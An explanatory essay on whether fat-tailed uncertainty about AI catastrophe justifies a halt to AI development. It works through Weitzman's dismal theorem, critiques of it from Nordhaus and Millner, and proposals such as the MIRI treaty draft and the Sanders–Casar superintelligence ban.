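# Does fat-tailed uncertainty about AI catastrophe justify stopping development outright?

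## What is the argument for stopping AI because of extreme risks?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Many AI researchers, and the heads of some of those companies, think such systems could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Some of these researchers want governments to halt the work, and they usually base their case on an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Another argument for a halt doesn't depend on such an estimate. The argument is that nobody knows how badly AI might go, so the worst cases, however improbable, outweigh whatever good it might do.

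The argument for stopping AI because of extreme risks resembles one that economists have encountered over climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved that uncertainty about the scale of a catastrophe can make the value of protection against it grow without limit, a result he named the dismal theorem.

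1. The loss that advanced AI could cause has no known limit.
2. Evidence cannot rule out the worst cases.
3. The expected loss (every possible loss, multiplied by its probability, and the products added up) therefore exceeds any finite benefit.
4. So AI development should stop.

People seldom make the argument in this bare form, which has two gaps. First, a loss that nobody can rule out may still be so improbable that it adds almost nothing to the expected loss. To show that the expected loss is overwhelming, the argument also needs a claim about how fast the probabilities shrink as the losses grow. Second, even an overwhelming expected loss justifies stopping development only if we assume that stopping removes the danger and creates no comparable one.

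### Catastrophe as likely, catastrophe as possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want a halt, but they argue from the near-certainty of disaster rather than from uncertainty about it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if people built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Anyone who accepts this claim doesn't need an argument about fat tails, because a near-certain disaster is a bad bet however one weighs risks.

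Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would fail if someone convincingly demonstrated that developers can make a superintelligence do what people want. The argument from extreme tails would still hold, since some chance of the worst outcome would remain. A proof that no outcome is infinitely bad would defeat the argument from extreme tails but leave Yudkowsky and Soares's unaffected.

Much of the public case for a halt lies between these positions. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, address readers who doubt that extinction is nearly certain. They write that many experts put the chance at around 10 percent and argue that this is already unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes stringent measures against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior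 researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues from a smaller probability. According to Wiblin's (2026) interview summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord reckons that even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused. Both arguments multiply a stated probability by a finite loss, so they depend on that probability and not on the shape of the tail.

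### Expected utility and the coefficient η

Economists compare a risky option with a safe one by giving each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. For each option, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. The total is the option's expected utility, and the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

A thousand dollars means more to a poor household than to a rich one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. The risk aversion coefficient, η, measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. At consumption c, one more unit is worth c^(−η), so doubling consumption halves that value when η = 1 and cuts it to a quarter when η = 2. Adding up the value of each unit gives the utility function u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of c when η = 1.

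Suppose a country consumes 100 units a year, and a new technology offers it an even chance of 200 or 50. Average consumption under the gamble is 125. The guaranteed level of consumption that the country would value as much as the gamble depends on η.

| η | The gamble is worth as much as a certain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 125 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 69 |

At η = 1, the country is indifferent between adopting the technology and keeping its present 100 units. At any higher η, it should reject the technology, even though adopting it would make the country richer on average.

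A second consequence matters more for the argument about AI. With η = 2, the utility function is −1/c. Utility never rises above zero, however large consumption becomes, but it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. An even chance of infinite consumption or half the present level is therefore worth exactly as much as keeping the present level. Any η above 1 likewise gives utility an upper bound but no lower bound. The claim that the expected loss could exceed any benefit relies heavily on this asymmetry, so it will carry little weight with someone who thinks utility has a lower bound.

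### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is its far end, where the extreme outcomes lie. In a thin tail, probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme. In a fat tail, it falls more slowly, so very extreme outcomes keep a noticeable share of the probability. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, concedes some "wiggle room" in the boundary between the two. His standard example of a thin tail is the Normal distribution, or bell curve, and his example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, in which probability falls as a power of the outcome.

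Weitzman compared the two curves on climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global average surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave 3°C as its best estimate and called a range of 2 to 4.5°C likely. Weitzman fitted both curves to the same two judgements, a 50 percent chance that sensitivity is at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance that it is at least 4.5°C. He then compared the probabilities the curves gave for higher values.

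| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat tail (Pareto) | Thin tail (Normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

At 10°C, the Pareto curve gives a probability 20,000 times higher than the Normal curve does. Each doubling of the temperature divides the Pareto probability by about eight, while the Normal probability falls by a larger factor with each further degree. Two scientists could agree about everything the data cover and still disagree this much about the outcome that matters most. Weitzman did not claim to know which curve was right. He called any attempt to attach probabilities to values above 4.5°C little more than speculation, and noted only that the published estimates were closer to the Pareto figures.

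A fat tail in temperature does not by itself produce an enormous expected loss. The standard economic model of the time put the damage from 10°C of warming at 19 percent of world output. Weitzman calculated that if the economy grows by 2 percent a year for two centuries, that damage leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. With damages so mild, the shape of the temperature distribution hardly matters. He therefore focused on the tail of the welfare loss, which depends on temperatures, damages and η, and considered how fast probabilities fall in that tail compared with how fast harm rises.

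With η = 2 again, a fall in consumption to a hundredth of its present level is about ten times as bad as a fall to a tenth, and a fall to a thousandth is about ten times worse again. If each step is also ten times less likely than the one before, every step adds about the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If each step is a hundred times less likely, the contributions shrink and the total settles at a modest figure. Yet probabilities that fall a hundredfold at each step still make a fat tail by Weitzman's definition. Someone who argues for a stop therefore has to show that the probabilities fall slowly enough for the total to grow without limit, which a fat tail alone does not guarantee.

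### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty means not knowing the odds of an outcome, or not knowing which model generates them. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921. A roulette player, by contrast, knows the odds but not where the ball will land. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, illustrated the difference in his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury). The chance that a given house catches fire in a given year is about 1 in 300. Long records establish that figure, so insurers can price policies and cities can decide how many firefighters to hire. Records are thin for events that would end the species, so estimates come from models and expert judgement. Some of the gravest dangers may be ones nobody has yet thought of.

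Deep uncertainty and fat tails are different, since a distribution can be known exactly and still have a fat tail. But Weitzman gave a reason why deep uncertainty tends to produce fat tails. Most events fall near the middle of a distribution, so past data provide little information about the far end. Someone who is unsure how wide the distribution is must average over the possible widths, and the widest candidates dominate that average in the tail. Suppose that an outcome follows a bell curve centered on zero, whose standard deviation is either 1 or 3 with equal probability. The chance of a result above 6 is one in a billion on the narrow curve and about 2.3 percent on the wide one. The average is just over 1 percent, almost all of it from the wide curve. A mixture of two bell curves still has a thin tail, but averaging over all the possible widths can produce a fat tail if there is no firm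 upper limit on the width.

This makes the claim that evidence cannot rule out the worst cases more than a remark that anything is possible. It also bears on what a government should do when experts disagree. Weitzman imagined a policymaker who gives even odds to a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one. In the climate table, averaging the two curves at 10°C gives 0.7 percent, which is half the fat-tailed figure but about 10,000 times the thin-tailed one. Weitzman thought the policymaker should therefore lean towards the fat-tailed advice, just as a homeowner does not flip a coin when one adviser recommends fire insurance and an equally credible one calls it unnecessary. The analogy is fair up to a point, but fire insurance has a known and modest price, unlike a permanent end to AI development.

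### What a stop would be

A stop halts frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, with no set end date, and lifts only when stated conditions are met. A pause lasts for a limited time, after which development resumes. Under managed deployment, development continues within limits on risk, speed or use that tighten or loosen with the evidence. If the tail argument works, it supports a stop, because a six-month delay alone would not make an unlimited loss acceptable.

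The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, is the most detailed plan for a stop. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10^22 and that limit would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit, so developers had already passed it. Owners could not keep more than 16 top-end AI chips of the time, together worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities, and some research on algorithms would become illegal. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan gives up benefits and the American lead, and that it could enable some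 authoritarian abuse.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It would also suspend development of the most advanced systems below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issues safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy those systems. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill sets prison terms of up to 20 years. In the terms used here, it combines a stop for superintelligence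 with something close to a pause for advanced AI, followed by managed deployment. The suspension has no fixed end date and would end when the department issues its rules, whether or not anyone has shown the technology to be safe.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and by early December 2026 it had not become law. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends in January 2027. *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar had named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

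Ord argues that a stop and a pause differ in substance. He signed a 2023 open letter asking developers to suspend the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. But in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he objects to the word "pause" because it implies that people want to reach superintelligence, only a little later. He prefers "moratorium", because work resumes by default when a pause ends, whereas a moratorium lasts until someone makes the case for resuming. He compares this to deciding against skydiving, a decision a person can still reverse on seeing good evidence that it is safe. He says he does not know where a moratorium should draw the line. If it set a ceiling on capability, it would be a stop at some point beyond present systems. The other options he mentions, such as a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a year, are forms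 of managed deployment. So is "Plan A", a proposed slowdown described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), under which economic growth would still roughly double every year.

### Who has compared AI with climate change

Economists have compared AI to climate change as a tail risk several times, though none of the comparisons below includes a call to stop development. Weitzman's list of other possible global catastrophes includes "runaway rogue computers", between pandemics and nuclear proliferation. He thought that each item might deserve its own rough estimate of tail probabilities and that climate change was especially worrying, but he gave no such estimate for computers.

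The comparison also appears in notes on a May 2023 lecture by the Stanford economist Chad Jones for Markus' Academy, an online series at Princeton. The notes describe AI and climate as similar because both are "fat-tail risks". This is probably not Jones's claim, because it comes from the introduction, which the economist Markus Brunnermeier gave. Jones's model has no fat tail. He assigns AI a definite risk of extinction and calculates how much of that risk a society should accept in return for growth. In one version, it should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption, but this result changes greatly with η.

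Leigh came closest to making the connection explicit, in the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026. He defined social welfare as W = E∫e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt, the expected total of utility over time, discounted at rate ρ, where S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A depression or a war lowers consumption for a while, whereas extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently and removes all later utility. That loss is vast but finite under the usual assumptions about discounting and growth, so Leigh's argument does not depend on an infinite loss.

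Leigh then discussed a later paper by Jones, from 2025, on how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI. In some versions of its model, it is worth spending 1 percent of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing, and in the main version more than 8 percent. Leigh said that the broader intuition "echoes" the dismal theorem, but added that Jones's result does not rely on it. One finding in the Australian Treasury text points towards stopping. In a model by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, some assumptions lead people to prefer that nobody develop transformative AI. Leigh reported this finding without adopting it as a policy.

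Deep uncertainty led him to a more moderate conclusion. He argued that when a mistake would be final, nobody can learn from it and try again, so uncertainty is a reason to put more weight on prevention. But he still supported cost–benefit analysis, because without it economists would lose a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. He advocated no single policy. His main complaint was that markets reward dangerous capability more than they reward defences against it. His remedies included more safety research and testing, and closer scrutiny of AI systems that help design their successors, even if this caused some delay.

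## What does Weitzman's dismal theorem prove?

Weitzman's theorem concerns how much consumption people today should give up to deliver one extra unit, with certainty, to people living in the future, say two centuries from now. That amount is small if those people will be rich, because the extra unit would be worth little to them, but it could be large if they might be destitute. Weitzman proved that the amount can exceed any limit when nobody knows how widely future consumption might vary.

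His model has two periods, the present and the future. Present consumption equals 1. Future consumption, C, is what remains after subtracting all the damage from climate change. Its logarithm, Y = ln C, measures growth between the periods: Y = 0 means no growth, and each fall of 2.3 in Y cuts consumption to a tenth. An extra unit is worth C^(−η) to people who consume C, which is the same as e^(−ηY). The price of a certain future unit is therefore

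β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where E stands for the expected value and β, which is at most 1, is the weight given to future welfare. This is the price of the first small unit. It does not settle how much a society should spend in total.

### When the spread is known

Suppose first that Y follows a bell curve with known mean μ and known standard deviation s. The price is then β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite for every s. Economists use this formula routinely, and the interest rates they apply to long-term projects are based on it.

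But the price rises steeply with s. With η = 2, no average growth and no discounting, it is 7.4 when s = 1, about 3,000 when s = 2 and 66 million when s = 3. So when s is unknown, the widest curves can dominate the average price, just as they dominated the tail in the previous section. In Weitzman's climate example, s corresponds roughly to climate sensitivity.

### Learning the spread from data

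Weitzman assumed that people learn about s as if from n separate observations of Y. He described each observation, very abstractly, as the finding of one scientific or economic study. People start with a prior, a distribution of their beliefs about s before they see any data, and update it by Bayes' rule.

Weitzman chose a prior proportional to s^(−m) because he thought a decision should not depend on the units of measurement, and only priors of this form meet that condition. People who claim no prior knowledge usually set m = 1, and a larger m puts less weight on wide spreads. (Weitzman wrote this exponent as k, but his critic William Nordhaus later used k for something else.) For a bell curve with a known mean, the derivation has four steps.

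1. The likelihood of the observations, given s, is proportional to s^(−n) × e^(−nv/2s²), where v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ.
2. Multiplying by the prior gives the updated distribution of s, proportional to s^(−(n+m)) × e^(−nv/2s²). For large s the exponential factor is close to 1, so the probability density falls as s^(−(n+m)).
3. Averaging the bell curves over all values of s gives the distribution of Y itself, with density proportional to [1 + (y−μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+m)/2).
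4. To find the price, multiply this density by e^(−ηy) and add up over all y. As y falls towards minus infinity, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially while the density shrinks only as |y|^(−(n+m)). The exponential eventually wins, and the sum is infinite.

The density in step 3 is a Student-t distribution with n + m − 1 degrees of freedom, although the 2009 paper gives n + m. In *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007), Weitzman correctly found n degrees of freedom for the case m = 1. With many observations, a Student-t curve looks almost exactly like a bell curve, with slightly more probability far from the center.

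More data make n larger, so the tail shrinks faster. But no finite amount of data makes it shrink exponentially, so the price stays infinite. The price depends on outcomes far outside the range of the data.

In an example with 20 observations, μ = 0, v = 1, m = 1 and η = 2, the contribution to the price from each level of Y rises as Y falls from 0 to −2.5, where consumption is 8 percent of its present level. The contribution then declines until Y = −8, as it would with a bell curve. Below that point, where consumption is less than a 3,000th of today's, it rises again and keeps rising however far Y falls. With five observations instead of 20, the contribution rises the whole way down. The theorem holds for any amount of data, but the amount of data determines how extreme an outcome must be before it matters.

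### What the proof needs

The result holds for almost any distribution, not just the bell curve. Weitzman let Y equal μ + sZ, where Z has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a density that is positive around zero. He also required the price to be finite when s is known. Even a distribution with a fixed worst case qualifies. Suppose Y is equally likely to take any value between −a and a, but nobody knows a, and the farthest of twenty observations is exactly 1 away from zero. With m = 1, the chance that a is greater than 2 is about one in a million, and the chance that it is greater than 10 is one in 10^20. The price is still infinite, because e^(−ηY) grows faster as Y falls than these probabilities shrink.

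Two other economists had supplied the main parts of the theorem. In a 1999 dissertation at Stanford, Michael Schwarz proved that uncertainty about scale gives the updated distribution a power-law tail of order n + m under general conditions. John Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that expected utility may fail to exist when η is constant, and that its existence can depend on small changes in the distribution or in prior information. Antony Millner, in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), credits Weitzman with combining the two results and interpreting them for climate policy. Weitzman published only a sketch of the proof and wrote that a rigorous version could be built on Schwarz's result.

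The proof relies on four assumptions.

- People have a finite amount of data about s.
- Their prior puts no upper limit on s, and its density falls no faster than some power of s.
- Consumption can come as close to zero as one likes.
- Relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero. A constant η satisfies this, but so do other utility functions.

The most appealing way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to drop the second assumption, since someone who knows a system well may have good grounds for ruling out enormous values of s. Weitzman accepted that a prior falling faster than any power would make the price finite, but objected that the price would then depend heavily on the details of that prior, which we cannot check against data. This objection is strong where the prior is a guess, but weaker where physics or long experience supports a limit on s.

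The discount weight β is not in the list because it only multiplies the price, and an infinite price multiplied by any positive β is still infinite. This conclusion was provocative in 2009, when climate economists were arguing mainly about discount rates. Weitzman took the theorem to mean that discount rates might matter less than how economists treat extreme disasters.

The theorem holds for any η above zero, so the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite even when η is below 1. But utility then has no upper bound, and the Student-t distribution's fat upper tail makes expected utility infinitely good. The fat lower tail makes expected utility infinitely bad only when η is above 1. Weitzman mostly used η = 2.

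### Putting a floor under consumption

Weitzman did not think that anyone would or should pay an infinite price. To make it finite, he introduced a level of consumption, D, at which people die, and did not evaluate consumption below that level. The formal theorem therefore states that, for any n and m, the price grows without bound as D approaches zero.

Weitzman tied D to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade consumption against a small change in their risk of death. Suppose someone who consumes $50,000 a year accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of dying for an extra $500. At that rate, a statistical life is worth $5 million, or 100 times annual consumption. He called this multiple λ. He thought 100 was a reasonable rough figure for one person and that the figure for a whole civilization was presumably much higher.

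With η = 2, the derivation is short. Set the utility of death at zero, so that the utility of consuming C is 1/D − 1/C for any C above D. A person who now consumes 1 has utility 1/D − 1. A small probability q of death costs that person q × (1/D − 1) in expected utility. At C = 1, a small amount of extra consumption adds the same amount of utility, so the compensation required is also q × (1/D − 1). By definition it is qλ. Hence λ = 1/D − 1, and

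D = 1/(1 + λ).

If λ = 100, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption, and if λ = 1,000 it is about 0.1 percent. For other values of η above 1, the floor is D = [1 + (η−1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

The floor also shows how much the theorem's infinity matters in practice. The following table gives the price of a guaranteed future unit in the earlier worked case, with 20 observations and with five. Both columns assume the same spread of observations and no discounting. If people knew that s = 1, the price would be 7.4.

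| Floor, as a share of present consumption | Price with 20 observations | Price with 5 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 780 |
| 1 in a million | 35 | 22 million |
| 1 in a billion | 5,300 | 3 trillion |
| None | infinite | infinite |

Moving the floor from a hundredth to a thousandth of present consumption hardly changes the price with 20 observations, but raises it thirteenfold with five. Weitzman acknowledged in general terms that for any floor, enough data bring the price close to its true value, but that for any given amount of data, a low enough floor makes the price as high as one likes. He concluded that conventional cost–benefit analysis works when knowledge is large relative to λ. The table also limits his claim about discounting. Discounting at 1 percent a year for two centuries multiplies each price by 0.13, which would reduce 15 to 2. That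 changes the price more than replacing a bell curve of known spread with a Student-t curve does at either of the two highest floors.

### How much would a society pay?

Willingness to pay is easier to interpret than the price of a future unit. Suppose a society that consumes 1 faces a probability q of ruin, with utility zero, and can remove the risk by giving up a share w of its consumption. With η = 2, it is indifferent when utility after paying equals expected utility without paying:

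1/D − 1/(1−w) = (1−q) × (1/D − 1).

Since 1/D = 1 + λ, the right-hand side is λ − qλ. Rearranging gives 1/(1−w) = 1 + qλ, and so

w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

Weitzman did not print this formula, but he gave one numerical example. He wrote that if λ = 1,000 and the probability q of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.005, society should be willing to pay about 83 percent of consumption to avoid it. The formula gives the same figure, because qλ is 5 and 5/6 is about 83 percent. If λ is 100 and q is unchanged, qλ is 0.5 and the figure falls to about 33 percent.

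| λ | Floor D | Willingness to pay to remove a 0.5% risk | Willingness to pay to remove a 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 50% |

Giving up a third of all consumption would be an extraordinary sacrifice, and giving up five-sixths would leave most of the world's people desperately poor. The difference comes entirely from a tenfold change in λ. Weitzman thought that, for the worst imaginable climate catastrophe, one could at best estimate λ to within a factor of about ten. He noted that estimates vary widely even for the value of a single human life, which is much better defined.

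Some critics dismissed the theorem on the grounds that infinities have no place in economics. Weitzman's answer was that a floor, a truncated distribution or a different utility function will each remove the infinity, but the finite and possibly very large number that remains depends on where the analyst happened to put the limit. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) added that he cared more about this sensitivity than about the mathematics he had used to express it.

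His 83 percent figure is nevertheless a poor illustration of a fat tail, because the formula behind it has only two outcomes, ruin and no ruin. The result depends on the product of one probability and one loss. A probability of 0.5 percent is also far from negligible. If it were one in a million, λ = 1,000 would justify paying only 0.1 percent of consumption. Fat tails matter earlier, when someone has to estimate the probability q of an outcome with no precedent.

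### Why a fat tail is not enough

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, simplified the theorem to show how much it depends on the exact shape of the tail. He left out the Bayesian updating and directly assumed a fat tail in consumption. The probability density at a consumption level c near zero is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The probability that consumption falls below c is proportional to c^(k+1).

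Expected utility is the area under the product of the density and utility. When η is above 1, utility is proportional to −c^(1−η), so the product behaves like −c^(k+1−η). The area under a power of c down to zero is finite only if the exponent is greater than −1, so expected utility is finite only if k + 2 − η > 0. Marginal utility is c^(−η), one power of c steeper, so expected marginal utility is finite only if k + 1 − η > 0. The price in Weitzman's theorem is proportional to expected marginal utility.

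| k | η | k + 2 − η | k + 1 − η | Expected utility | Price of a certain future unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | finite | finite |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | finite | infinite |
| 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | minus infinity | infinite |

All three distributions have fat tails, but only the last combination makes the expected loss infinite. Nordhaus concluded that for this to happen, the tail has to be very fat or risk aversion very high. When k = 1 and η = 2.5, the price is infinite but the expected loss is finite. In that case, people should certainly set something aside for the future, but the infinite price is no reason to set aside everything.

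In the previous section's example, η = 2 and each tenfold fall in consumption is a hundred times less likely than the one before, so k = 1. Expected utility is finite, as that section found, but k + 1 − η is zero, so the price of a guaranteed unit of consumption is infinite. Someone who argues for stopping AI because the expected loss is infinite needs the stronger condition, the one on expected utility.

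Weitzman's theorem avoids these conditions because it puts the fat tail in the logarithm of consumption. If ln C has a power-law tail, the chance that consumption falls below c shrinks more slowly than any positive power of c. In Nordhaus's terms, k is effectively −1. Then k + 1 − η is negative for every η above zero, and k + 2 − η is negative for every η above 1. This is why Weitzman needed so little risk aversion, and also why his result depends so heavily on his assumption about what the data measure. He wrote that he was simply pretending that people observe past values of Y directly.

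For climate change, the choice between the two kinds of tail depends on how damage rises with temperature. Most models of the time multiplied consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the rise in temperature and a is a small constant. Weitzman preferred e^(−aT²). If both formulas are set to take away 2.5 percent of consumption at 2.5°C, both leave about 90 percent at 5°C. At 20°C, the conventional formula leaves 38 percent and Weitzman's leaves 20 percent. At 30°C, the conventional formula leaves 21 percent and Weitzman's leaves less than 3 percent.

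Now suppose temperature has a power-law tail. With the conventional formula, consumption falls as a power of temperature, which gives Nordhaus's kind of tail, and the expected loss may be finite or infinite depending on the parameter values. With Weitzman's formula, the logarithm of consumption has the power-law tail, and for η above 1 the expected loss is infinite unless consumption has a floor. Weitzman admitted that he could not prove his formula was more reasonable at high temperatures, but said nobody could disprove it either.

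## Does the theorem tell a government what to do?

The dismal theorem is about the value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption. A government deciding about climate change or AI cannot buy such a unit. It chooses among policies that each cost something and change the odds of catastrophe to some degree, and Weitzman's model includes neither the costs nor those changes. Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had used the theorem to cast doubt on conventional cost–benefit analysis, even though the theorem doesn't include policies or compare costs with benefits.

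### The price of the first unit and the best amount

The theorem makes a society's marginal willingness to pay for protection infinite, but its total willingness to pay can still be finite. The marginal figure is the price per unit it would pay for a very small first amount of protection, while the total is what it would give up for all the protection on offer. Similarly, the graph of the square root function is infinitely steep at zero, yet the square root of 0.01 is only 0.1.

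Suppose a society can move a share a of its present consumption into the future. It then consumes 1 − a now and C + a later. The best choice of a makes U(1−a) + β × E[U(C+a)] as large as possible, where U is utility. At that point, the last unit moved costs the present exactly as much as it is worth to the future:

U′(1−a) = β × E[U′(C+a)]

Here U′ is marginal utility. At a = 0, the right-hand side is the theorem's infinite price and the left-hand side is finite, so the society should move something. At a = 1, the left-hand side is infinite because people today have nothing left, and the right-hand side is finite because the future has at least one unit, so the society should move less than everything. As a rises, the left-hand side rises steadily and the right-hand side falls, so they are equal at exactly one value between 0 and 1. Millner gives this proof in general form.

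The same equation implies a tighter limit. However bad the outlook, the society should never transfer more than half of what it has. Future consumption after the transfer is at least a, so the right-hand side cannot exceed U′(a). The two sides can then be equal only if 1 − a is at least a, which means that a is at most one half.

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, likewise concluded that only a finite amount of protection is worth buying in the situations where Weitzman's price applies. The economist Larry Karp made the same point with a simple lottery. The following table uses a lottery of this kind, in which future consumption is zero with probability p and otherwise equals today's, with η = 2. The first unit has an infinite price in every row.

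| Probability of zero consumption | Best share to move, no discounting | Best share to move, discounting at 1% a year for a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 13% |
| 1% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.6% | 0.08% |

When p is 5 percent, discounting lowers the best share from 22 to 13 percent, about as much as cutting p to 1 percent would. According to Millner, Karp found that the best transfer was about as sensitive to the discount rate as to the probability of catastrophe. That counts against Weitzman's suggestion that extreme disasters could make discounting secondary. But the infinite price still affects the figures in the table. Without discounting, cutting the probability of catastrophe a thousandfold, from 0.1 percent to one in a million, reduces the best sacrifice only tenfold.

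A stop to AI development is one large purchase, so what matters is its total value rather than the price of the first unit. Jones estimates such a total in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. If the risk is spread over two decades, Jones reckons that spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. But the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so a policy that removed half of it would be worth about half as much.

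The value of protection also depends on which futures it works in. Horowitz and Lange point out that an analyst has to consider both what an investment yields in each possible future and how much extra consumption is worth in that future. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that consumption falls to a thousandth of its present level, and otherwise it stays the same. With η = 2, a little extra consumption is worth a million times as much in the ruined future as in the normal one. Without discounting, a small investment that pays one unit in both futures is worth about 1,001, while one that pays only in the normal future is worth about 1. A safety program that works in every case except the worst would resemble the second investment.

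### When rare events should change a policy

Nordhaus sorted problems by how the best policy changes as an analyst considers rarer and rarer events. In his example, planners writing a building code first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, and conclude that nobody should build within 100 meters of a fault. They then lower the threshold to 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent, and so on, repeating the analysis each time.

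If the answer stays close to 100 meters, Nordhaus calls the result tail irrelevance. If the distance grows but eventually settles, the problem has weak tail dominance. Rare earthquakes then matter a good deal, but the planners can still find a best distance. Under strong tail dominance, which is the case the dismal theorem describes, the distance grows to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, so there is no best distance.

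A problem can have strong tail dominance in its expected loss but none in the choice of policy. Nordhaus imagined asteroids so destructive that the expected loss is infinite, and supposed that no policy could prevent the worst impacts. Those impacts are then equally likely whatever a government does, so the infinite expected loss gives it no reason to choose one policy over another. It should leave those impacts out and compare its options on everything else.

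Nordhaus also looked for strong tail dominance in economic history, examining falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were fairly common, at about 1 percent of observations, and most of the largest came from wars and swings in commodity prices. But beyond that size, falls became rarer quite quickly as their size increased. Nordhaus estimated that Weitzman's price would be infinite only if η were about 4 or more, which he thought was higher than the risk aversion economists normally observe.

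He concluded that nobody had yet found a clear case of strong tail dominance, though he named "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that call for careful attention to tails. His evidence is reassuring about wars and depressions but much less so about a global catastrophe, because every country in the data had surviving neighbors or other countries that could trade with it or send aid, and no historical record can include the end of humanity.

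### When nobody can guarantee protection

The proof that a finite amount of protection is best assumes a guaranteed transfer. A society that moves 10 percent of its consumption into the future knows that its descendants will have at least that much. Millner thought this guarantee unrealistic for climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that a catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. Spending on emissions cuts changes the odds of catastrophe without guaranteeing anyone a minimum level of consumption.

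He therefore let *a* be the share of consumption spent on abatement, and let it determine how quickly the probability of extreme warming falls. His condition for a finite expected loss follows in three steps.

1. At high temperatures T, consumption falls as T^(−γ). The number γ measures the steepness of damages, so with γ = 2, doubling the warming cuts consumption to a quarter.
2. With η above 1, the loss of utility grows as T^(γ(η−1)), while the probability density of warming falls as T^(−g(a)). A larger g(a) means a thinner tail.
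3. The expected loss is the area under the product of the two, T^(γ(η−1) − g(a)). This area is finite only if the exponent is less than −1, which requires

g(a) > 1 + γ(η − 1).

Steeper damages and greater risk aversion both make the condition harder to meet. Millner distinguished three cases.

- The condition holds at every level of abatement, even zero. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis then works, and some best level exists.
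- The condition fails up to a level d and holds above it. Society should then spend more than d, and can weigh costs and benefits in the usual way from there.
- The condition fails at every level. No partial measure then makes the expected loss finite, and both marginal and total willingness to pay are infinite.

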